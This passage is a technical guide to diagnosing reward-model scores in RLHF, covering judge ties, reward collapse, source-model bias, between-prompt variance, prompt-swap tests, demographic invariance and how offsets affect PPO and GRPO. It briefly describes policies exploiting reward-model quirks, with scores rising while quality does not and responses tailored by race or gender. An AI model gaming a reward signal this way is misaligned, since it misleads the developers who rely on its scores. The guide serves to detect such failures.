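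Commercial judges often don't provide these probabilities. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked for ten ratings of each response and averaged them. Even then, Sonnet gave the same average to both responses in 36 per cent of pairs from the same prompt, and Haiku did so in 27 per cent. With ties counted as errors, Sonnet's accuracy was 48 per cent and Haiku's was 55 per cent. On the pairs they did separate, it was 75 and 76 per cent. A low accuracy figure can therefore come from a coarse scale instead of poor judgement. To find out which ties matter, people can compare about 50 tied pairs without seeing the ratings. If they usually agree on which response is better, the judge needs a finer scale, more detailed criteria or direct comparisons between responses.

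Missing ratings can also distort the plot. Each judge received 55,536 requests, and about 1.4 per cent of Haiku's replies and 0.5 per cent of Sonnet's contained no usable rating, mostly because they hit the length limit. Training code that records missing ratings as zero adds a small hump at the low end of the plot and penalises responses for a fault in the judge's reply.

### When every prompt gets the same distribution

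Some scores are badly spaced because the training data contain only rankings. Suppose annotators rank four responses to each prompt, and the reward model can give scores from 0 to 4. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss over all six pairs gives scores of about 4, 2.8, 1.2 and 0. These scores don't depend on the prompt, so they are the same for a question with one correct answer and three wrong ones as for four stories of steadily decreasing quality. For the factual question, one high score and three low ones would be better. Song and colleagues described this problem in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023).

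This strict form of collapse occurs only if the reward model is flexible enough to fit every prompt separately and is trained until the loss stops falling. Most teams train on their preference data only once, so such collapse is less likely. To test for it, developers can take prompts with several ranked responses from the training data, rescale each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1, and plot the scores for factual and open-ended prompts separately. Nearly identical plots suggest that the spacing between scores comes from the loss rather than the responses.

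Labels that record how much better one response is than another can supply the missing information. Viswanathan and colleagues note that Afsharrad and colleagues (2026) train reward models on such labels. A simpler version subtracts the gap in human ratings from the difference between the two responses' scores inside the Bradley-Terry loss, so a pair with a larger rating gap needs a larger score difference. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this on two small models, training each five times. Pairwise accuracy rose from 63.2 to 65.6 per cent for the smaller model and stayed at 66.8 per cent for the larger one. The ranges across runs overlapped, so it is uncertain whether the method improves ranking. Better spacing between scores would not necessarily raise pairwise accuracy, however.

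### Scores that favour particular source models

Splitting the histogram by the language model that wrote each response can reveal another bias, in which the reward model overvalues certain models' responses. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used five reward models to score many language models' answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval. It compared each language model's average score with its Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers. The two generally rose together, but Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model tuned on preference data, sometimes scored above models with much higher Elo ratings. The other overvalued models had also gone through preference training.

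Zhu and colleagues measure the bias by comparing two win rates. Elo ratings E_O and E_R imply that the overvalued model should beat a reference model with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_R − E_O)/400))

The reward model's estimate, P̂, is the average of σ(score of the overvalued model's response − score of the reference model's response). The mismatch is |P̂ − P| divided by the larger of P and 1 − P. If the overvalued model's Elo rating is 100 points lower than the reference model's, P is 0.36, and a P̂ of 0.68 gives a mismatch of 0.50.

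To correct the bias, they add a constant to the overvalued model's scores, chosen to make P̂ match P. They then use the adjusted scores to relabel pairs of responses and fine-tune the reward model on the relabelled pairs. For the reward model with the largest mismatch, 0.64, this raised accuracy on RM-Bench's chat questions from 68.7 to 73.9 per cent and its overall average from 69.9 to 71.5. Fine-tuning on the same responses without the correction barely changed either figure. The overall average did not improve for the reward model with the smallest mismatch, 0.16.

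A constant bonus for one source doesn't directly affect training with RLOO or GRPO, because the responses in a group usually all come from the same policy and subtracting the group mean removes the bonus. The features that earned the bonus are a greater concern, because some of the policy's responses will have more of them than others. A policy trained against the reward model may also start to resemble the overvalued models, and its average score would then rise faster than its quality. Comparing each checkpoint's average score with an independent evaluation can detect this. Elo ratings are an imperfect reference too, because Arena voters use different prompts and have their own stylistic preferences.

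### How the distribution moves during training

A histogram of reward scores on the preference dataset can't show a run stalling, because neither the responses nor the reward model changes during training. It can also be much wider than the histogram of the policy's own scores, even at the start of training. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from 17 language models of varying strength. Suppose that, for a given prompt, scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 between models and 0.3 between one model's responses. The dataset's scores for that prompt then have a standard deviation of about 1.04, more than three times the policy's. The reward model may easily separate weak models from strong ones while barely separating the responses that the policy has to learn from.

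How training changes a policy's scores depends on the shape of their original distribution. If the starting scores for a prompt are normally distributed with variance v, the optimal policy reweights responses by exp(r/β), which raises the mean score by v/β and leaves the spread unchanged. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and β = 0.25, the mean rises by 1.0. If the starting scores are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, reweighting concentrates them near 1, and with β = 0.1 their standard deviation falls from 0.29 to 0.10. The differences between bounded scores can therefore become too small to be useful, even when the reward model still ranks responses correctly.

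| Change between checkpoints | Likely reading | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Moves right, similar width | The policy is learning to score higher | Compare with an independent evaluation |
| Stays put, similar width | The policy hardly moves, or moves without direction | Check the drift, learning rate and penalty |
| Stays put, becomes narrower | The responses are becoming alike | Read several groups and check their variety |
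| Moves right and piles up at a limit | The scale is running out | Plot the scores before any limit applies |
| Grows a separate hump at the far right | Some responses share a high-scoring pattern | Read the responses in that hump |

The policy can also move beyond the range in which the reward model is reliable. Hong and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well an ordinary reward model agreed with ArmoRM on new prompts. Agreement was 0.705 when the responses came from familiar language models and 0.587 when they came from unfamiliar ones, which a policy late in training resembles in some ways.

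A simple warning sign is a large share of the policy's responses scoring above the 99th percentile of the reward model's scores on its training data. Few of the starting policy's responses should score that high. If half do by the middle of a run, the reward model is scoring texts for which it had almost no comparable examples. Developers can then collect preference pairs from the current policy and retrain the reward model on them. Razin and colleagues' experiments support this approach, since reward models trained on the policy's own responses separated and ranked those responses better.

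## Is the score set by the prompt or by the response?

A histogram of scores can be wide even when the reward model barely separates responses to the same prompt. If every response to one prompt scores about 4 and every response to another scores about −2, the scores span six points. But the policy can change only its responses, and for each prompt those score nearly the same. The between-prompt share measures how much of the spread comes from differences between prompts. Prompt swaps, which score a fixed response under other prompts, help explain those differences.

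### Why preference training leaves prompt offsets alone

Let r be any reward model and c(x) an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding it to every score gives a second reward model, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + c(x) − r(x, y⁻) − c(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the scores only through this difference, so r and r′ have the same loss on every preference pair. They also have the same margins, pairwise accuracy and best-of-N choices. The derivative of the loss with respect to c(x) is zero, so training does not correct an offset. More preference data doesn't help either if both responses in each pair answer the same prompt.

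Offsets are probably a by-product of what the network learns about responses. If answers with numbered steps tend to win comparisons, the network may learn to score numbered steps highly. Every response to a request for instructions then gets about the same increase in score.

Regression on human ratings does constrain the offset. For n responses to one prompt, let e be the score minus the rating for each response, and ē its average. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the average squared error into two parts:

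(1/n) Σ (e − ē)² + (average score − average rating)²

Adding c(x) changes the second part but not the first. If the ratings for a prompt average 3 and the scores average 5, the offset alone adds 4 to the loss, so training lowers the scores.

Their experiments support this, with some qualifications. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2, five times with each loss. On the older HelpSteer dataset, the between-prompt share was 0.42 to 0.48 after regression and 0.60 to 0.76 after Bradley-Terry training, but on HelpSteer2 the two ranges overlapped. They also tuned each loss separately, so the learning rate and the number of passes through the data differed too.

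The mechanism is clearer in a variant of the regression, where a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to output 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the rejected one, giving every prompt the same target average of 0.5. Its share on HelpSteer2 was only 0.11 to 0.16. Despite this low share, it ranked fewer HelpSteer pairs correctly (62.9 per cent) than models trained with Bradley-Terry (66.8 per cent) or by regression on the actual ratings (68.1 per cent).

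A per-prompt offset matters whenever someone compares scores across prompts, for example by keeping the top 30 per cent of a dataset or applying a single threshold to it. Policies' average scores are comparable only if they are computed on the same prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave five policies different subsets of prompts in 20 random assignments and ranked the policies by average score. Depending on the reward model, the ranking differed from the full-set ranking in 0 to 12 of the 20 assignments.

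Differences between prompts also add noise to reward curves. If the average scores of prompts have a standard deviation of 1 and each batch contains 64 new prompts, the batch average has a standard deviation of about 0.125 even if the policy has stopped changing. Fluctuations of that size can hide slow progress, so it is safer to plot the reward on a fixed set of prompts.

### Calculating the between-prompt share

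Each score is the average for its prompt plus the response's deviation from that average. The between-prompt share is

S = between-prompt variance / (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance)

Statisticians call this an intraclass correlation, because it equals the correlation between the scores of two randomly chosen responses to the same prompt.

| Prompt | Scores | Average | Within-prompt variance |
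|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1, 4.0, 3.9, 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.005 |
| B | −1.9, −2.0, −2.1, −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.005 |

These are population variances, which divide the sum of squares by the number of values. The two averages lie 3 above and 3 below the overall mean of 1, so the between-prompt variance is 9. Its share of the total variance is 9/9.005, or 0.9994.

Subtracting 4 from every score for prompt A and adding 2 to every score for prompt B makes both averages zero. The share falls from 0.9994 to 0, but no response changes rank within its prompt. Offsets like these can produce any share from 0 up to, but not including, 1 without affecting pairwise accuracy.

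With only a few responses per prompt, the simple formula overstates the share. The average of a small group varies by chance, which looks like a difference between prompts. If the prompt has no effect at all, the formula still gives about 1/k for k responses per prompt, so 0.5 with two responses and 0.1 with ten. The usual correction is

S = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) · MSW)

MSW is the sum of squared deviations from the prompt averages, divided by the number of responses minus the number of prompts. MSB is k times the variance of the prompt averages, where the variance uses the number of prompts minus one as its divisor. For prompts A and B, MSW is 0.0067, MSB is 72 and the corrected share is 0.9996. The correction barely matters here, but it is essential for datasets with two responses per prompt. The corrected share can be slightly negative when the true share is near zero.

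The share depends on the scale of the scores. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a judge on HelpSteer2, the share was 0.32 for its average ratings, 0.38 for the log-odds of the top rating and 0.46 for ranks. Developers should therefore calculate the share from the scores that training uses. The scores from the variance measurement are enough for this calculation.

### How large a share is normal?

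The *Poolwise* preprint has the most extensive measurements. The table shows how often each of the preprint's six main reward models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters, ranked HelpSteer2 pairs in the same order as the human raters.

| Scorer | Share, HelpSteer2 | Share, HelpSteer | Agreement with raters, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.53 | 0.56 | 77% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.65 | 75% |
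| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.64 | 0.61 | 73% |
| ArmoRM, helpfulness output | 0.51 | 0.49 | 73% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.58 | 74% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.45 | 70% |
| Human ratings | −0.01 | 0.26 | |

Tulu-3's share on HelpSteer2 is almost twice URM's, yet the two agree with the raters about equally often. All eighteen public scorers tested on HelpSteer in the preprint, including models with 70 billion parameters or more, had shares between 0.45 and 0.65. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, used as judges, had shares of 0.60 and 0.55. A high share is therefore common among scorers that rank responses well and is not a fault by itself.

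URM has the lowest share of the six on HelpSteer2 but one of the higher shares on HelpSteer, so the share depends on the dataset as well as the reward model. The type of training does not predict the share well among public models. Three of the six (ArmoRM, URM and DPA) learned from ratings and the other three from preference pairs, and the two groups overlap on both datasets.

Some of the gap between models and people comes from disagreement between annotators. HelpSteer had one annotator per response, so this disagreement adds variance within prompts and lowers the human share. Adjusting for it raises the human share from 0.26 to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable a single annotator is. At 0.55, the human ratings would be about as clustered by prompt as many of the models' scores.

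HelpSteer2's annotators rated the two responses to each prompt in sequence, which may have led them to use the scale to contrast the responses. The two ratings are slightly negatively correlated (−0.08). A human share near zero may therefore reflect the rating procedure as much as the quality of the responses.

The share also depends on the mix of prompts. The six shares ranged from 0.28 to 0.45 on HelpSteer2's single-turn prompts alone. DPA had a share of 0.36 on single-turn prompts and 0.82 on longer conversations. The choice of output can matter just as much. On HelpSteer2, ArmoRM's combined score had a share of 0.81, compared with 0.51 for its helpfulness output. Comparing two reward models therefore requires the same prompts and responses, and the output that each model would supply to training.

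### Real differences between prompts, and artefacts

Some prompts draw better responses than others, so their average scores should differ. Most language models can name a capital city, for example, but many make mistakes on a long legal question. On HelpSteer, the six reward models' average scores for a prompt correlated with its average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58.

Part of that correlation arises because both averages cover the same four responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore took the score from one half of each prompt's responses and the human rating from the other half. The correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.31. Human ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38, so the models captured a good part of the difference between prompts that people agree on. On HelpSteer2, the same test gave correlations within 0.08 of zero, so the clustering there has little to do with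 how helpful people found the responses to each prompt.

They also predicted each score from the response's own rating and the rating of another response to the same prompt. On HelpSteer, the other response's rating had a small positive effect in all six models, 0.11 to 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.59 for the response's own rating. Real differences between prompts could explain this. Noise in a single annotator's rating could also explain it, because the other response's rating would then add information about the first response's quality.

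The effect of prompt length looks more like an artefact. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts at the median length, and all 17 models tested gave lower scores to responses to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings barely differed between the two halves. Splitting the prompts by topic changed the average score by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

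Developers can repeat this comparison for length, topic, language, prompt template and source dataset. For each group of prompts, they need the average score and independent quality ratings for perhaps 50 responses. If two groups differ by a standard deviation in score but not in rated quality, the gap is an artefact. If the ratings differ by a similar amount, the gap is probably real and removing it would discard information.

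Another approach is to predict a prompt's average score before any response exists. According to Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2026) do this from the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, in order to choose a language model for each prompt (routing). In *Poolwise*'s own version, the embedding explained 7 to 31 per cent of the variance in average scores on new prompts, while prompt length and the number of turns explained 1 to 24 per cent.

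On the prompts used to fit the predictor, the embedding seemed to explain 38 to 53 per cent, so this test needs held-out prompts. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Hasanaliyev and colleagues had 32 responses per prompt and HelpSteer2 has two. A successful prediction also doesn't prove that the differences are artefacts, because a question's difficulty is often apparent before anyone answers it.

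### What each prompt swap isolates

Changing one half of the input while keeping the other half fixed gives more direct evidence.

| Test | Input | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt | Every response under one instruction, such as "Please respond." | Similarity among the responses themselves |
| Fixed reply | Every prompt with the same polite, empty reply | An offset that applies to any text |
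| Random wrong prompts | Each response under four unrelated prompts | The penalty for a complete mismatch |
| Similar wrong prompts | Each response under related prompts that ask for something else | Whether the task matters, or only the topic |
| Paraphrases | Each response under three rewordings of its own prompt | Sensitivity to wording |

Swapping prompt x for x′ changes the score by c(x′) − c(x), in addition to any effect of mismatch, so a single swap can be misleading. Averaging over many random swaps largely solves this, because each prompt's offset is added about as often as it is subtracted. As a further control, when the fixed reply replaced the real response, the original prompt outscored four random ones in 19 to 21 per cent of cases, against 20 per cent by chance. With the real response, the original prompt outscored them in 88 per cent of cases for Tulu-3 and 94 to 99 per cent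 for the other five models, so the match between prompt and response clearly affects these scores.

The size of the drop in score is more informative when the wrong prompt is similar to the right one. The table shows the average drop for two of the models, in standard deviations of the original scores.

| Replacement prompt | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Tulu-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Four random prompts | 3.16 | 1.09 |
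| Related task | 2.16 | 1.08 |
| Narrower question | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| Broader question | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The last two rows come from a smaller set of fewer than 200 single-turn prompts, on which the random-prompt penalties were slightly larger. Skywork's penalty shrinks steadily as the replacement prompt gets closer to the original. Tulu-3's penalty is the same for a related task as for a random prompt. A competent policy often answers only part of a question but rarely answers an entirely different one, so the lower rows are closer to the mistakes that training has to correct.

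These units make a reward model with a high between-prompt share look less sensitive than it is, because differences between prompts inflate the standard deviation. Dividing by the within-prompt standard deviation avoids this. If the between-prompt share is S, the within-prompt standard deviation is √(1 − S) times the overall one. With this correction, Tulu-3's random-prompt penalty becomes 1.8 and URM's rises from 3.25 to 4.0, so Tulu-3 is still less sensitive, but by a smaller factor.

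The prompt's wording had a comparatively small effect: differences between three paraphrases of each prompt accounted for only 1 to 5 per cent of the variance in scores. This result is less certain for long prompts, because about a tenth of the prompts had no usable paraphrase and these were mostly longer ones.

In multi-turn conversations, the earlier turns are part of the prompt. Removing everything before the last user message changed the score of the final response by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, depending on the model. Training code that drops the earlier turns by mistake would therefore change the prompt for every multi-turn example. Printing the formatted text would reveal this error.

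### Why clustering survives a generic prompt

In the *Poolwise* tests, replacing every prompt with the same instruction did not eliminate the differences between prompts. The six models' shares on HelpSteer2 were 0.44 to 0.59 under a generic prompt, compared with 0.34 to 0.64 under the real ones. URM's share rose from 0.34 to 0.59.

Responses carry information about their prompts, so a reward model can give similar scores to responses to the same prompt even when the prompt is hidden. Four recipes for lentil soup, for example, share their subject, vocabulary, length and layout, and resemble one another far more than a contract clause. Hiding the prompt also makes it harder to tell a good recipe from one that includes an ingredient the cook is allergic to, so score differences within the group may shrink, which would raise the share of variation between prompts.

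Subtracting one share from the other does not give the prompt's contribution, because the two shares can be similar even when the scores behind them differ. With responses grouped by their original prompt, the groups' average scores under the real and generic prompts correlated at 0.81 for Tulu-3, but at only 0.14 for URM and 0.13 for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. For those two models, largely different groups scored highest with the generic prompts. On HelpSteer, the scores' correlation with human ratings fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15 when a generic instruction replaced the real prompts.

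If a single offset per prompt caused most of the clustering, the fixed reply would score highest under the same prompts as the real responses do. The correlation between the fixed reply's scores and the real responses' scores ranged from −0.30 for DPA to 0.40 for Tulu-3, which is too weak for a pure offset to explain most of the clustering. The test is imperfect because the fixed reply suits some prompts better than others. The clustering probably reflects real quality, features that responses to the same prompt share, and offsets, in proportions that differ between models.

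### When the ranking ignores the prompt

The opposite fault is a score that depends on the response alone. A preference dataset rarely contains the same two responses under different prompts, so a reward model can lower its training loss without using the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model. They took preference pairs from two of its training datasets and replaced each prompt with random others. The margins between the two responses' scores stayed centred on their original values.

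This is compatible with the large penalties in *Poolwise* because Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the score of one response, while Mao and colleagues measured the margin between two. If a wrong prompt lowers both scores by 3 points, each response has a large penalty but the margin doesn't change. A reward model can penalize off-topic responses and still rank on-topic ones by features unrelated to the request.

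*Poolwise* also measured how closely score differences within a prompt followed differences in human ratings. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on HelpSteer2, a rating difference of one standard deviation corresponded to a score difference of 0.40 standard deviations with the right prompt and 0.13 with random wrong ones. For Tulu-3, the figures were 0.30 and 0.23, so most of the relationship between its scores and human ratings on this dataset doesn't depend on the right prompt. That is not necessarily a fault, since clear and coherent writing is better under most prompts.

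Mao and colleagues separate the two influences by writing the score as a prompt-related part plus a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response. For a given pair of responses, let m(x) be the margin under prompt x. The prompt-free gap g is the number that satisfies

average of σ( m(x) − g ) over prompts = 1/2

The average gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce these two responses. The average falls steadily as g rises, so a binary search finds g without training another model. Suppose three prompts have equal weight, and the margin is 3 under the pair's own prompt and 1 and −1 under the other two. Then g is 1, because σ(2) + σ(0) + σ(−2) = 1.5, an average of 0.5, and the prompt-related gap under the pair's own prompt is 3 − 1 = 2. If the three margins were 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9 instead, almost all of the margin would be prompt-free.

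Mao and colleagues use this prompt-free gap to choose training data. At each step, the reward model trains on pairs with small gaps, and pairs with large gaps go back into the pool for later. They report that this improved both the reward model's performance on new data and the policies trained against it.

Random prompts are a limited diagnostic because neither response answers an unrelated question, so no ranking is correct and an unchanged margin is not an error. Prompts that should reverse the ranking are a stricter test. A developer can take a one-sentence answer and a detailed explanation of the same topic, then score both under a request for a single sentence and under a request for full detail. The short answer should score higher under the first prompt and the detailed one under the second. If the same response scores higher under both prompts across 50 such examples, the ranking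 does not reflect an explicit instruction.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to strengthen the link to the prompt during training. They first train a separate decoder that takes a response and reconstructs a numerical representation of its prompt. A response that addresses the request should allow a close reconstruction, while padding and flattery should contribute little. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the reconstruction errors for the preferred and rejected responses, the new loss is

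−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + k · (s⁺ − s⁻) )

where k sets the strength of the extra term. With k = 1 and an error 0.4 lower for the preferred response, the reward model needs a margin 0.4 larger to reach the same loss. It therefore learns more from pairs in which the preferred response fits the prompt better.

The decoder learned from 20,000 prompts with four responses each. Its error was lower for a preferred response than for a stylistic rewrite of that response in up to 87.7 per cent of cases, but it distinguished preferred from rejected responses no better than chance. Relevance to the prompt is therefore different from human preference, since a fully relevant response can still be wrong. Adding the extra term to a 9-billion-parameter reward model raised its RewardBench accuracy from 83.2 to 86.8 per cent.

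The method is weak on refusals. A good refusal of a harmful request may contain little of the request's content, so its reconstruction error can be higher than a dangerous answer's. Lu and colleagues turn off the extra term when the preferred response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than a set threshold. A prompt-swap test has a similar limitation, because a polite refusal can suit many harmful requests equally well. Results for refusals are best reported separately.

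### The same response for different people

A swap can also change a single detail that should not matter. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a person as black or white, or as female or male. They used 1,737 pairs in which this detail should not affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. A small language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored each response with both versions of the prompt. The analysis included only responses with no demographic wording to change, so the response text was identical in both cases.

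| | White minus black prompt | Male minus female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in score | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Comparisons in which the white or male prompt scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average for responses written for the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Average for responses written for the black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

The average of the last two rows, about 0.24 for race and 0.23 for gender, is a constant increase for the white or male version. GRPO removes this offset because it compares responses to the same prompt. Half the difference between the rows, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, is a bonus that responses receive under the prompt that produced them. GRPO does not remove this bonus because it varies with the response. The bonus is more harmful to training because it rewards a policy for writing different answers for different groups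 even when the request is the same.

The differences are on the reward model's own scale, so their practical size depends on the within-prompt standard deviation. They also vary a lot around the average. The typical difference, ignoring its sign, was 0.51 for race and 0.44 for gender, about twice the average in the first row. Some responses must therefore have scored higher under the black or female prompt.

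When Demir and colleagues trained a policy against this reward model with GRPO, the reward rose, but language-model judges rated the policy lower for equal treatment. The team then added a term that pulls the average scores for the two versions together. Prompt offsets make that comparison unreliable, because the averages can differ even when the answers are equally good. A better version of the term scores both sets of responses under the same prompt, after swapping words such as "he" and "she", so any offset cancels. This version received the highest ratings from the judges and slowed the growth of the differences, but it did not return the policy to its starting point.

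The same design works for any detail that should be irrelevant, such as a user's name or a greeting before the question. Developers collect responses to both versions of each prompt and score every response under both. They then calculate how much each score changes from the first version to the second, and average the changes separately for the responses written to each version. The mean of the two averages is the offset, and half the difference between them is the bonus for tailoring.

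### Reading the share with the other measurements

The between-prompt share is a ratio, so it can't show whether score differences within a prompt are large enough to learn from. That depends on how the within-prompt variance compares with the noise from harmless edits. The swap penalty measures something else, whether the score depends on the response answering the prompt.

| Between-prompt share | Within-prompt variance | Penalty for a wrong prompt | Likely reading |
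|---|---|---|---|
| High | Well above noise | Large | Common in sound reward models; compare scores only within prompts |
| High | Close to noise | Large | The score detects irrelevant text but can't separate the policy's responses |
| High | Close to noise | Near zero | The response hardly affects the score; check the formatting and the end marker |
| Low | Well above noise | Near zero | The score reflects the response alone; try prompts that should reverse the ranking |
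| Any | Well above noise | Large for random prompts, near zero for similar ones | The score follows the topic but not the task |

No study has established cut-offs for these categories. On two datasets of general requests, the *Poolwise* results give rough reference ranges of 0.3 to 0.65 for the share and 1 to 4 standard deviations for the random-prompt penalty. Neither measure is suitable for ranking reward models. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used nine scorers to select the best 30 per cent of HelpSteer responses, neither the scorer with the lowest share nor the one with the largest random-prompt penalty made the best selection.

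The rule is to look at the within-prompt variance first and use the share to explain it. Prompts A and B have a share above 0.999 and a within-prompt standard deviation of 0.07. If harmless edits move the scores by a standard deviation of 0.06, noise accounts for about 72 per cent of the within-prompt variance, and the policy has little to learn from. If the edits move the scores by only 0.01, noise accounts for 2 per cent. The small differences are then consistent, and a policy trained by comparing responses to the same prompt can still learn from them, provided the drift penalty is weak enough relative to the differences.

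## What does a prompt-dominated score do to training, and what repairs it?

An offset that raises every score for one prompt doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make training slow or erratic, depending on how the algorithm turns scores into advantages. Prompts A and B from the previous section can serve as a test case, with scores of 4.1, 4.0, 3.9 and 4.0 for A and −1.9, −2.0, −2.1 and −2.0 for B.

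### Why an offset cancels on average but adds noise

The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, multiplies each response's score by ∇ log π(y|x), the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely. An offset c(x) therefore adds c(x) · ∇ log π(y|x) to the update. Averaged over the responses that the policy writes, this comes to

Σ π(y|x) · c(x) · ∇ log π(y|x) = c(x) · ∇ Σ π(y|x) = c(x) · ∇ 1 = 0

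The probabilities of all responses to a prompt always add up to 1, so their sum has no gradient. Adding the same offset to every response's score therefore doesn't change the expected update, however large the offset is.

However, the offset matters in real updates because they use samples. Suppose the policy has only two responses to prompt A, with scores of 4.1 and 3.9 and a probability of 0.5 each. One parameter sets the log-odds of the first response, so the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second.

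| | No baseline | Baseline of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Update if the policy samples the first response | 2.05 | 0.05 |
| Update if it samples the second | −1.95 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation | 2.00 | 0 |

Without a baseline, the noise in one sample is 40 times the signal, and it takes 1,600 samples to average the noise down to the size of the signal. The variance grows with the square of the offset, so if the scores were 8.1 and 7.9, the same precision would take 6,400 samples. The baseline removes all the noise only because this example is so simple, but it also helps in general. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a baseline that depends only on the prompt as the classical remedy for REINFORCE's high variance.

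The cancellation fails if the code divides each response's update by its length, L(y). The offset then contributes c(x) · ∇E[1/L(y)], so a positive offset pushes the policy towards shorter responses and a negative one towards longer responses. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this division in GRPO's formula and in every popular open-source PPO implementation it examined. A group baseline removes the offset before the division, but in PPO the offset can bias length until the value function has learned it. Clipping can also disrupt the cancellation because it drops some tokens from the sum.

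### Prompts A and B under three methods

The table shows the advantages three methods compute from the same scores. The PPO column assumes that the code divides the scores by the batch standard deviation and that the value function already predicts each prompt's average exactly.

| Response | Standardised over the batch, no prompt baseline | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 4.1 | 1.03 | 0.033 | 1.41 |
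| A, 4.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A, 3.9 | 0.97 | −0.033 | −1.41 |
| B, −1.9 | −0.97 | 0.033 | 1.41 |
| B, −2.0 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B, −2.1 | −1.03 | −0.033 | −1.41 |

Standardising over the batch subtracts the mean of all eight scores, which is 1, and divides by their standard deviation, which is about 3. Every response to A then gets a positive advantage, even the worst, and every response to B gets a negative one, even the best. These effects cancel over many batches, but within one batch the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it wrote for A and less likely to repeat whatever it wrote for B. If the code also clips standardised scores at, say, 0.8, all four responses to A get the same score, so the update no longer favours the better ones.

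PPO starts in much the same position. If a new value function predicts 1 for both prompts, the advantages before any rescaling are about +3 for A and −3 for B. Their signs become informative only once the value function predicts roughly 4 for A and −2 for B. Initialising the value function from the reward model's weights may shorten this phase. *BiasGRPO* (2026) warns that value estimates can be unreliable in nuanced domains such as reducing social bias, which can make training unstable.

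Explained variance, the usual measure of a value function's fit, can hide the problem. If the function's predictions are off by 0.3 on each prompt, it still explains about 99 per cent of the variance in these scores, because nearly all of that variance lies between prompts. Yet the error is three times the gap between the best response to prompt A and the average one. A more useful test compares the prediction at the end of each prompt with the mean score of several responses sampled for that prompt. The typical error should be smaller than the standard deviation of scores within a prompt.

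Even with a perfect value function, dividing scores by the batch standard deviation shrinks a difference of 0.1 between two responses to 0.033. If the code rescales the scores but not the drift penalty, the penalty becomes three times stronger relative to the scores. With β = 0.05, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better response by 7.4 at the optimum, but a difference of 0.033 only doubles them. A stronger penalty could remove most of the remaining preference for the better response.

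GRPO subtracts each group's own mean, so the six-point gap between A and B disappears. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.07, so a score 0.1 above the mean gets an advantage of 1.41. This uses the formula in *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of responses. Code that divides by one less than that number gives 1.22. A prompt with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 4 would get the same advantages as A, although its differences are ten times larger.

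This helps only if the small differences are meaningful. If harmless edits move roughly normally distributed scores by a standard deviation of 0.06, this noise reverses the order of about a third of response pairs, and GRPO still assigns those responses full-sized advantages. If the edits move the scores by only 0.01, about one pair in twenty is reversed, and the magnified differences are mostly usable.

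### Which symptoms to expect

| Method | Advantages in the log | Reward and drift |
|---|---|---|
| Batch standardisation without a prompt baseline | Same sign for almost all responses to a prompt | Reward flat or oscillating while the drift grows |
| PPO, before the value function learns the offset | Same sign for almost all responses to a prompt | Erratic reward, high value loss |
| PPO, afterwards | Close to zero | Flat reward, little drift |
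| RLOO | Close to zero | Flat reward, little drift, unless the penalty is weak |
| GRPO, differences mostly noise | Normal size | Flat reward while the drift grows |
| GRPO, consistent differences unrelated to quality | Normal size | Reward rises but quality does not |

GRPO's logs are the easiest to misread because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the advantages a normal size even when the scores in a group barely differ. Logging the standard deviation before the division shows how much the code magnifies those differences.

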